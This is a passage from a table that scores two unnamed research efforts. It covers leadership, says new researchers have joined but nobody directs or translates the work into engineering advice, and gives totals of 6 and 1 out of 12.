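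| Leadership | 1: New researchers have joined, but nobody directs the work as a whole | 1: New researchers have joined, but nobody is responsible for turning theorems into engineering advice |
| Total out of 12 | 6, with no zeros | 1, with zeros for everything except leadership |
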